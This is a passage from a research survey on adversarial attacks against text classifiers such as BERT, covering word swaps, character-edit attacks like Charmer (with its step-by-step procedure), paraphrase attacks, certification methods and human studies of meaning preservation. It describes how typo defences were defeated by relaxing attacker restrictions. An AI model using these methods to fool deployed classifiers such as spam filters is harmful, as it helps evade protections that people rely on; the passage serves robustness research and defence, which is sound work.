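Dong and colleagues also argue that word swaps preserve grammar and meaning better than other attacks do, and are very hard to notice. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) agree in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. They say that spelling and grammar checkers catch most character edits and clumsy insertions, and that paraphrasing programs often fail to keep the meaning. If this is right, a model should give the same answer after a word swap, because the altered text is still ordinary English with the same meaning.

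Jia and colleagues relied on a study by Alzantot and colleagues for evidence that the swaps are harmless. In that study, twenty volunteers read 100 successfully altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues give no comparable figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the other 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement or carelessness. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, not far below the midpoint of 2.5, so the volunteers evidently noticed the changes even though they mostly chose the original label.

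This is decent evidence about the reviews the volunteers read, which came from an attack that could change at most 20% of the words. It is weaker evidence about the perturbation set of Jia and colleagues, where an attacker may change every replaceable word.

### A huge set with a simple structure

Nobody can list 10^31 texts, but the independence of the positions sometimes makes listing them unnecessary. Suppose that a very simple model gives each word a score, adds up the scores and answers "negative" if the total is below zero. For the three-word review, let the scores be:

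- awful −3.0, dreadful −2.8, terrible −2.5, horrible −1.6;
- film 0.1, movie 0.2, picture 0.6;
- really −0.2, truly 0.7.

An attacker who wants the answer "positive" does best by choosing the word with the highest score at each position. That gives "Horrible picture, truly", which totals −1.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 = −0.3, still negative. Checking nine scores therefore proves that the model is right on all 24 texts. For a long review, the number of scores to check is the sum of the set sizes, a few hundred or a few thousand, while the number of texts is their product.

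Neural networks don't simply add up words, so the effect of one substitution can depend on another. In the earlier example of "a slow film with a weak ending", "flimsy" fooled the model only after "slow" had become "leisurely". Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the most damaging combination is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Replacing the network with its straight-line approximation around the original text again splits the problem into a separate choice at each position. But the approximation is accurate only close to the original, and the vectors of synonyms can lie far apart, so attacks that rely on the approximation often do badly.

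Lei and colleagues also found a case between these two, proving that swaps have diminishing returns in two simplified kinds of network. Letting the attacker change one more position never helps more than it would have when fewer positions were open. A greedy attack on such a network is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The proof requires strong simplifications, such as a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. For realistic networks, researchers can instead calculate limits on the effect of swaps at each position and carry these limits through the network.

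Restricting the number of swaps also makes the problem manageable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that the number of texts with at most r swaps grows only polynomially with length when r is fixed. A review with 100 replaceable words and four substitutes for each has a full perturbation set of 5^100 texts, or about 10^70. Only about 10.4 million of those contain three swaps or fewer, and a computer can check them one by one.

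Yang and colleagues also estimated what share of the allowed texts a model gets right. This takes little work because the number of random samples needed does not depend on the size of the set. Drawing more than ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples is enough to get within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1,060 texts, whether the set has a million members or 10^271.

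Their results for BERT on IMDB reviews show how rare the errors can be. An attack fooled the model on nearly 90% of reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90% of the neighbourhoods tested, the model withstood random swaps with a probability above 0.9, so someone who swapped words at random would seldom have found a version that fooled it.

Ordinary users don't search for these errors, but according to Jia's thesis, the search is still a way of finding gaps in what a language model has learned, whether or not a real attacker would ever exploit them. Jia compares the attack program to the interrogator in the Turing test, who is hostile only to make sure that the questions are hard and varied enough. This is a good reason to use worst-case tests in research. It doesn't show that a model with a poor worst-case score will often fail in use, and the figures from Yang and colleagues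 suggest that it may not.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Jia and colleagues call robustness to word swaps "a necessary (but not sufficient) property of models that truly understand language". Jia's thesis bases this on systematicity, the idea from cognitive science that anyone able to understand one sentence can also understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "John likes the dog" also understands "The dog likes John". Similarly, a model that classifies a sentence correctly and has learned a synonym for one of its words should still classify the sentence correctly after the swap. Jia calls this "a very basic test of systematicity".

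Jia prefers to start with basic tests because it is hard to predict where a neural network will fail. With older models, researchers could often identify a weakness from the design. For example, a model that only counts words can't account for their order. A large neural network can in principle learn almost any pattern, and high benchmark scores don't show which patterns it has learned. It therefore makes sense to check the simplest ones first.

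Let H be the set of all rewordings of a text that leave the correct label unchanged, and let B be the perturbation set. If B lies entirely inside H, a model must be right on all of B to be right on all of H. A single error on B therefore shows that the model is not robust to harmless rewording in general.

A model that withstands every word substitution can still fail on other rewordings. "I want those two hours back" is a fair rewording of "Awful film, really", but it is not among the 24 texts, and a model could get all 24 right and still misclassify it. Even a model that ignores the text and always answers "negative" withstands every possible swap in every negative review. The argument also doesn't imply that a model that withstands the swaps on 75% of reviews is closer to general robustness than one that withstands them on 40%.

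All of this depends on B lying inside H, meaning that the swaps are harmless. If some swaps change the correct label, the benchmark will count right answers as errors. An attack makes the problem worse because it searches for texts on which the model's answer changes. A model that reads carefully will change its answer when the correct label changes, so even a small share of such swaps can lower its score a lot. Training a model to withstand the whole set would then teach it to ignore differences that change the correct label.

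A person can check a single failure by reading the altered text. If replacing "found" with "discovered" makes the model label a negative review as positive, the model is plainly wrong, even if the rest of the word list is bad. But a failure rate is only as trustworthy as the typical text that the attack finds.

The two versions of the stepping-stone claim also require different evidence. Jia and colleagues hoped to extend their method. They thought interval bounds could in principle handle typing errors, wanted to add word insertions and deletions, and didn't know whether the bounds would be useful for translation. Dong and colleagues were talking about the robustness itself. Evidence for their version would be that models that withstand word swaps also do better on other changes. This has to be tested, because it doesn't follow from the argument about sets.

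The method did not carry over directly to typing errors, the next problem Jia took up. For these, the thesis uses a different technique, which translates misspelled words into a smaller set of shared codes before they are passed to the model. Jia explains that interval bounds restrict the design of the network and work poorly when it has many layers.

### Why not give all synonyms one vector?

If a model gave all neighbouring words the same vector, swapping one for another could not change its output, so nobody would need an attack or a proof. Jia and colleagues decided against this because chains of neighbours link 19,122 words, including "good" and "bad", which would then all have the same vector.

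Dong and colleagues trained a model on text in which words that could be swapped for each other were merged into one. It classified 71.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, and since no allowed swap could change its input, its robust accuracy was also 71.3%. Their own defence reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under the genetic attack. This comparison slightly understates how well merging does, because 71.3% is a guarantee and 79.0% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The best guarantee that Jia and colleagues obtained on IMDB was 74.2%, only about three points above the merged-word model.

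So merging lowers clean accuracy a lot, but less than one might expect for a model that can't distinguish "good" from "bad". The model presumably relies on the words that have no neighbours. If so, a model can reach fairly high robust accuracy on film reviews while representing the words' meanings only very crudely.

Wang and colleagues proposed a compromise that merges words but stops the chains from growing. Their program goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. If a word has no code yet, the program gives it the code of its closest neighbour that has one, or uses the word itself as the code if no neighbour does. It then gives that code to any neighbours still without one. Only the ten nearest words within a fixed distance count as neighbours.

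On IMDB, this defence lowered one recurrent network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 86.8% and raised its accuracy under PWWS from 2.2% to 77.3%. For BERT, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, and accuracy under PWWS rose from 40.7% to 89.3%. The defence does not guarantee robustness, because two neighbouring words can still get different codes. The codes and the attacks also used the same counter-fitted vectors, so the defence had merged many of the words that the attacker would try to swap. Li, Xu and colleagues later ruled out this kind of advantage in their comparison of defences.

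To check whether merging loses important distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words from the dictionary. A network's accuracy at sorting the articles by topic fell by only 2.4%. They found this reassuring, but it mostly shows that a topic classifier doesn't need every word. Merging could do more harm in a task like natural language inference, where a single word can decide the answer.

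The chain from "good" to "bad" is also a problem for the claim that every swap is harmless. Swapping one neighbour at a time along the chain turns "a good film", which is positive, into "a bad film", which is negative. If every text in between has a definite label, at least one allowed swap must change the correct label, and a model that correctly classifies the texts before and after that swap will count as failing on at least one of them. The neighbour lists on their own therefore can't all be label-preserving, though the language-model filter may block that swap in a particular sentence, and a long review seldom depends on one adjective.

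## The cases for character edits, paraphrases and realistic attackers

The stepping-stone claim assumes that word substitutions are the right place to start. Some critics prefer to change single characters, because a few typos rarely change a text's meaning. Others prefer to reword whole sentences, because people who say the same thing rarely differ only in their choice of synonyms. Security researchers object for another reason, which is that the permitted changes should depend on what an attacker wants to achieve.

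### Texts within a few edits

The edit distance between two texts, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the least number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each one edit from "Hello", and "Haloo" is two edits away. A program computes the distance d(S, T) by working through both texts from the left. If S′ and T′ are the same texts without their first characters, the rules are:

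- if one text is empty, d(S, T) is the length of the other;
- if the first characters match, d(S, T) = d(S′, T′);
- otherwise, d(S, T) = 1 + min{ d(S′, T′), d(S′, T), d(S, T′) }, where the three options stand for a replacement, a deletion and an insertion.

The threat model then allows every text T with d(S, T) ≤ k, for some small number k. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu et al., 2024) gives a simple way to list these texts. It puts an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so a text of n characters has 2n + 1 positions. An edit can then insert a character by filling an empty slot or delete one by emptying a filled slot. With an alphabet of m characters, at most (m + 1)(2n + 1) texts lie within one edit.

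The review "Awful film, really" has 18 characters. With an alphabet of 60, at most 61 × 37 = 2,257 texts lie within one character edit of it, and at most about 5.7 million lie within two. The set grows exponentially with the number of edits allowed, but a program can always check whether a text belongs to it. The rule is as exact as a substitution list, and nobody has to decide which words are synonyms.

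### Why many researchers set character edits aside

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, agree with Wang and colleagues that spell checkers are enough to stop most character edits. They add that readers notice these edits because changing a character often produces a non-word. Zhang and colleagues conclude that character edits are unlikely to work against a real system, and accept them only as a way to make a model more robust.

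Spell checkers proved less reliable than this suggests. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked a BERT model that classified short film reviews. One well-chosen character edit per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. They also misspelled nearly every longer word in a set of reviews and ran the best free spell checker they could find on the result. It got 11.2% of the words wrong.

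Their own defence puts a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser predicts each intended word from the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, together with the rest of the sentence. If it can't identify a word, a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary makes the prediction. Adding this fallback cut the word recognition error rate to 6.9%, and the defence restored BERT's accuracy under the one-edit attack to 75%.

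Recognising more words did not always make the classifier more robust. Pruthi and colleagues found that robustness also depends on the recogniser's sensitivity, meaning how many different outputs an attacker can provoke from it. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats most misspellings as the same "unknown word", so the attacker can do little more than blank out words. A classifier that reads characters or pieces of words receives a different input for each misspelling, which gives the attacker more options. These classifiers were more vulnerable in the paper's tests.

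In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) extended the idea of fewer outputs. They let the attacker make one edit in every word of a sentence, so the set of possible inputs has the same structure as the word-swap set. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. The defence assigns each vocabulary word a code, gives each misspelling the code of the most common word it could have come from, and passes only the codes to BERT.

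Grouping words that share a misspelling creates the same chains as grouping synonyms. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", so they need the same code if typos are never to change a word's code. "Abet" also shares a typo with "about", so "at" and "about" would end up with the same code too, although they have no typo in common. Jones and colleagues therefore balanced keeping common words apart against limiting the number of codes an attacker can reach from each word. They started with every word in its own group and merged groups only while a score combining the two aims improved.

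With so few possible codes, they could compute robust accuracy exactly, which is rarely possible for word swaps. For 66% of the short film reviews, all the permitted misspellings produced the same sequence of codes, so one run of the model covered them all. Robust accuracy averaged 71.3% over six tasks. BERT with the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues scored 35.3% under a fairly weak attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 35.3%. The encoding reduced clean accuracy to 76.1%, from 86.2% for ordinary BERT.

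Results like these made character edits look like a problem that a good preprocessing step could handle, and interest moved to word-level attacks.

### Charmer and the limits on the attacker

Abad Rocamora and colleagues think the field moved on too early. They argue that a handful of character edits keeps the meaning better than a series of word swaps does, and they cite a finding by other researchers that 56.5% of one word-level attack's outputs had changed meaning. Their attack, Charmer, works as follows:

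1. It puts a test character, a space, into each of the 2n + 1 positions in turn and records how much this helps the best wrong answer against the correct one.
2. It keeps the 20 positions with the greatest effect and tries every character of the alphabet in each, as well as deletion.
3. It keeps the most damaging of these texts. If the model's answer is still correct, it goes back to step 1 with the new text, up to a fixed number of edits.

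Charmer and several older attacks were run on a BERT model that sorts AG News articles into four topics. Charmer could make up to 20 edits per article. The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses as a filter.

| Attack | Unit changed | Attack success rate | Average character edits | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | characters | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 |
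| Pruthi and colleagues | characters | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| TextFooler | words | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 |
| BERT-Attack | words | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | words | 17.1% | 15.1 | 0.97 |

The success rate is impressive, and Charmer also fooled BERT on at least 97% of texts in the other tasks. The comparison of edit counts is less informative because counting characters favours an attack that changes characters. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits and changes almost nothing for a reader, while replacing "not" with "now" takes one edit and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

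That example also shows that character edits, like word swaps, can change the correct label. "This is now funny" is one edit from "This is not funny", and "funny" is two edits from "unfunny". Charmer could make up to ten edits on the shorter texts, which is more than enough to delete a "not". The case for character edits is that a small k should make such changes rare, which is plausible for a long news article but less so for a ten-word review.

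The more damaging result concerns the typo defences of Pruthi and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues. Both groups had restricted the attacker, partly because research had shown that people can read words with jumbled letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five restrictions: the attacker cannot change a word's first character, change its last character, edit words of fewer than four characters, edit a word twice, or edit anything except lowercase English letters. They trained both defences on short film reviews and then lifted one restriction at a time.

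| Restriction lifted | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Short words | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| No word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| First character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.2% | 98.09% |

With all five restrictions lifted, Charmer succeeded every time against both defences. Against robust encodings, allowing characters other than lowercase letters was enough to raise its success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%, probably because Jones and colleagues treat anything outside their list of typos as an unknown word. An attacker can therefore hide "terrible" from the model by putting a digit in the middle of it, though any reader would still recognise the word.

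This shows that the limits Jones and colleagues set on the attacker were too narrow to support the belief that preprocessing had solved the problem. It doesn't refute their guarantee, which covered only the edits they specified, and Charmer had almost no effect within those limits. They restricted the attacker so that each word stayed readable, but a sentence can keep its meaning even if one word is lost. They could add more edits to the list, but words would then share more typos and would presumably be harder to tell apart.

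Abad Rocamora and colleagues are more optimistic about adversarial training. When they trained BERT on Charmer's one-edit attacks, the success rate of those attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%.

### Proofs for edit distance

Proofs are easier when each position has a fixed list of possible words, which edit distance doesn't provide. Interval bound propagation, the proof method that Jia and colleagues adapted from image recognition, assumes that every altered input has the same length, but insertions and deletions change the length. It also needs a narrow range of options at each position, but a character edit can fall anywhere, so the ranges would have to be wide enough to include every text of that length. Researchers have found two ways around these problems.

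Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words at random. Their method makes thousands of copies of a text, drops each word from each copy with probability p, and lets a classifier vote on what remains. Suppose an attacker has edited r words. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining text could just as well have come from the original. The attack can therefore shift each answer's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. If the winning answer has at least a share a of the votes and the runner-up at most b, the answer is safe for

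r = ⌊ log_p( (2 + b − a) / 2 ) ⌋ edits.

With p = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, this gives five edits. The shares are estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

The defence can use any classifier, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues used RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. The guarantee covered at least two edits for half of the IMDB reviews. Accuracy on unedited reviews was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% without the defence.

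These edits insert, delete or replace whole words. A misspelled word counts as one replacement, and so does swapping "good" for "terrible". The guarantee is therefore too broad for film reviews, because it includes edits that change the correct label. Huang, Marchant and colleagues similarly suggest that IMDB lost the most accuracy because a single word such as "not" can matter a lot to the verdict.

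Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give guarantees against single-character edits without sampling. They calculate an upper bound G, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much one edit can reduce the correct answer's lead over another answer. If the lead is g, the model is safe for at least ⌊g / G⌋ edits. To get G, they bound the effect of each layer separately and multiply the bounds. During training, they divide each layer's output by its bound, which keeps G at 1 or below. One run of the model then provides both the answer and the guarantee.

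On AG News, the model's clean accuracy was 74.8%, and its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. The bound is loose, because testing every possible single edit showed that the same model withstood them all on 62.1% of articles. That exhaustive test took about 30 seconds per article, while certification took a hundredth of a second.

The networks had only one convolutional layer, and the method doesn't extend to transformers, the design behind BERT and today's large language models. Transformers usually read text in chunks of several characters, so one edit can change how the text is divided. A standard transformer also has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for every input. On IMDB, the method certified 31.4% of reviews against one character edit, while Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% against word swaps at every position. The two sets of changes are too different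 to compare directly, but proofs for word lists are clearly more advanced.

### Rewording whole sentences

Supporters of paraphrase tests point out that neither kind of edit resembles the way people reword things. People often change the structure of a sentence too, for example by moving a clause to the front.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a program to paraphrase sentences into a chosen grammatical structure. They used more than 50 million sentence pairs, each consisting of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart back into English. A parser identified the grammatical structure of both sentences, and the program learned to produce the second sentence from the first and the structure of the second. To make the program easier to use, they trained another network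 to fill in the full structure from a short template giving only its top two levels, such as "noun phrase, then verb phrase". In one case, the program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which changed a classifier's output.

They made ten paraphrases of each short film review, using ten templates drawn at random. A review counted as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. Paraphrasing broke 41.8% of the reviews, compared with 20.2% when they translated each review into Czech and back, which mostly changed words, not structure. The program wrote the paraphrases without using the classifier's output, so a search guided by the classifier's scores would probably break more. Adding paraphrases to the training data lowered the share of broken reviews to 31.4% and left clean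 accuracy almost unchanged, though the test used the same templates as the training.

Iyyer and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 100 of the adversarial reviews, and the labels matched the originals 77.1% of the time, so some of the apparent failures weren't failures. In a separate test on general sentences, workers judged that 18.3% of the program's outputs were not paraphrases and another 19.3% were ungrammatical paraphrases. The program does worst when the template doesn't suit the sentence. For example, "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes".

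Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, looked for simpler changes that work on many texts. They first found individual rewordings that kept the meaning but changed a model's answer, then generalised them into replacement rules. A rule might change "What is" to "What's" wherever it occurs, for example. In their user studies, the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. Retraining the models on altered texts reduced the number of bugs.

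Replacement rules are almost as exact as a word list. A program can check whether a rule produced a given text, and a person has to judge each rule only once. But the rules cover only rewordings that someone has thought of or a search has found. No rule is likely to turn "Awful film, really" into "I want those two hours back".

Without a list, researchers need another way to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. They often use a second model, which can also be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example with a premise about two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack program changed the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model under attack correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so a standard attack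 would have recorded the encoder's mistake as an error by the attacked model.

Morris then tried to fool the similarity models by replacing at least three words per text with their opposites. Changing "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old" in one review left its similarity to the original at 0.92. An attack that used synonyms produced a version that scored 0.96. Only a threshold between 0.92 and 0.96 would separate the two, but the standard rules that Li, Xu and colleagues proposed set it at 0.84, below both scores. Still, attacks that used synonyms succeeded more than twice as often as those that used opposites, so the filter removes many bad candidates.

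Word-swap attacks also rely on such filters, so they have this problem too. But they choose from a list of candidate words, which limits the damage when the filter fails. A paraphrase generator can write anything, so the second model, or a human reader, is the only check on its output.

### Starting from what attackers want

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the whole practice of making small changes to correctly classified inputs. They wrote mainly about images, but their argument also applies to text. In their view, most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". An attacker seldom has to start from a particular input or hide the changes.

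They want a threat model to be clearly defined and to reflect the goals of attackers on real systems. It should also be non-trivial, meaning that neither side has a practical method that always wins. Anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one real situation that fits it. They sort these situations by what the attacker may submit:

- **Indistinguishable changes:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that no person can detect.
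- **Content-preserving changes:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it visibly, as long as the content survives.
- **Non-suspicious inputs:** the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a genuine input.
- **Content-constrained inputs:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as malware that still runs.
- **Unconstrained inputs:** the attacker may submit anything at all.

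One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers see the difference and don't mind, because they want the attack to succeed. A defence against invisible changes to pixels would not help here.

Spam is the closest equivalent in text. Gilmer and colleagues mention a distinction from older research between spammers who need to deliver one particular message and spammers who are happy to get any message through. The second kind can write a new advertisement from scratch, so its distance from an earlier message doesn't matter. Both kinds can misspell words. Pruthi and colleagues note that spammers have long done so, as have people evading internet censorship. For these attackers, it doesn't matter much that readers notice character edits.

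The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. Word-swap benchmarks usually fix the model first and let the attacker respond. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. A spam filter retrained daily is somewhere between these two cases.

Chen and colleagues took up the question for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). Huang, Marchant and colleagues followed their recommendations on data when testing CERT-ED, and included spam and unreliable news because attackers may have little reason to fool a model that rates film reviews or sorts news by topic. The guarantees were larger on these added data, with a median of six word edits for spam and eight for one of the news collections, compared with two for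 IMDB. But the tests still used the older limit on the attacker, a maximum number of word edits. The average message in the spam collection has 228 words, and a spammer can easily change more than six.

The objection is strong against papers that present word-swap robustness as a security measure, but weaker against Jia's argument, which is about research rather than security. Gilmer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not criticising work with such motives. Their approach also makes a common benchmark harder to build, because the permitted inputs differ from one system to the next and often only a person can judge whether a text still does what the attacker needs.

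The table sets the four approaches side by side.

| | Word substitutions | Character edits | Paraphrases | Realistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit changed | whole words, one for one | single characters | the wording and structure of a sentence | whatever serves the attacker's aim |
| Membership test | look up each word in its list | compute the edit distance | a person or a second model judges | depends on the system, often a person judges |
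| Size of the set | median of 10^31 for an IMDB review | thousands for one edit of a short text, growing exponentially with more | no known limit | often no limit |
| Grammar | mostly intact, though swaps can clash | misspellings are common | mostly intact, with some garbled outputs | matters only if the aim requires it |
| Meaning | depends on the word list | usually clear after a few edits, but "not" can become "now" | depends on the generator and the filter | only the attacker's message has to survive |
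| Ease of detection | hard for spelling and grammar checkers | easy for readers, unreliable for programs | hard if the sentence is fluent | varies, and attackers may not care |
| Available proofs | interval bounds over the whole set | exact checks for restricted typos, Lipschitz bounds for small networks, random deletion for word-level edits | none for paraphrases in general | only for parts of the set, such as a few word edits |

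## Whether the substituted words keep the meaning

Word substitutions are a necessary test of robustness only if the swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. As evidence that they do, Jia and colleagues cited a study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which twenty volunteers mostly gave altered film reviews their original labels. From 2020, other researchers showed altered texts to more readers, asked stricter questions and got much worse results.

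### Four constraints on an altered text

Researchers had not agreed on what an attack on text must preserve when Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four kinds of constraint in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

- **Semantics:** the meaning stays the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammaticality:** the change adds no errors of grammar, as "Shall I compares thee" would.
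- **Overlap:** the two texts stay close as strings of characters, for example within a set edit distance. Writing "5umm3r's" uses up some of that distance.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader doesn't suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but sounds wrong for Shakespeare.

An attacker may need only some of these, depending on the situation. Word-substitution attacks generally aim for all four.

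Attackers try to preserve meaning because the correct label normally stays the same if the meaning does. Morris and colleagues mention an exception, a classifier that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. With film reviews, it is far more common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same. Changing "a dull comedy" to "a dull drama" alters the meaning, but the review is still negative. Most studies of these attacks ask readers about meaning, although the benchmark only requires that the correct label stay the same.

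### What readers said about two attacks

Morris and colleagues tested the genetic attack and TextFooler on film reviews and Yelp reviews. For each attack on each dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the model and collected ten ratings of each from paid crowdworkers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

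Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, which corresponds to "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

Earlier studies often had raters judge how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues think this makes the attacks look better than they are, because two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even if the one changed word reverses the verdict. Highlighting the changes probably makes the attacks look worse, since it draws attention to words that an ordinary reader might pass over. Also, on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer. The exact averages therefore deserve little weight, but readers plainly did not accept the typical altered text as equivalent to the original.

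The attacks did poorly on the other constraints too. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Crowdworkers asked whether a short film review was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, though a human reader might well have judged the altered review negative too.

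### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues then looked for filter settings that readers would accept, leaving TextFooler's search method unchanged. They had crowdworkers judge pairs of words, and used the answers to raise the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, from 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they had tested. They next generated texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any swap that made LanguageTool report a new error.

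| Texts | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

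The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the success rate rose to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

They conclude that models such as BERT are fairly robust to synonym swaps that keep meaning and grammar. This conclusion is a little too strong, because strict filters also remove good swaps. The thresholds are set at the point where readers agree on average, so they exclude some words that readers had accepted. An attacker with a perfect list of synonyms would have more swaps available than this attack did.

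The strict attack's success rate of 5% to 15% is far below 90%, but it still found real errors. In the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive, though no reader would take the new sentence as praise for the film.

The same experiments showed that Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack because TextFooler had looser rules about which words count as similar, not because its greedy search was better. With identical filters on short film reviews, the genetic search was slightly more successful, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. Under TextFooler's filters, it fooled BERT on 95.0% of reviews, against 91.1% for the greedy search. Under the strict filters, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%.

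### From single swaps to whole texts

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on BERT models that classify news articles and Yelp reviews. They drew 100 word swaps from each attack and showed each swap separately to crowdworkers, with a few words of context. The crowdworkers rated how much they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

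| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 1.85 | 3% |

Another 100 word pairs per attack, shown without context, gave similar results for most attacks. PWWS, however, averaged 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it, presumably because WordNet supplies words related to a different sense of the original.

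An altered text usually contains several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every swap is. Let v be the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the swaps in a text are independent of one another, then

P(valid text) ≈ Σ_i p(i) · v^i

For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so a text with one swap is valid 24% of the time, a text with two swaps 0.24² = 5.8%, and a text with three 0.24³ = 1.4%. Suppose 10% of the successful attacks change one word, 20% change two and 70% change three. The share of successful attacks that are valid is then 0.10 × 24% + 0.20 × 5.8% + 0.70 × 1.4%, or about 4.5%, and more than half of the valid ones change only one word.

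Using the actual numbers of word swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of those from Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack. Their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning comes from these estimates.

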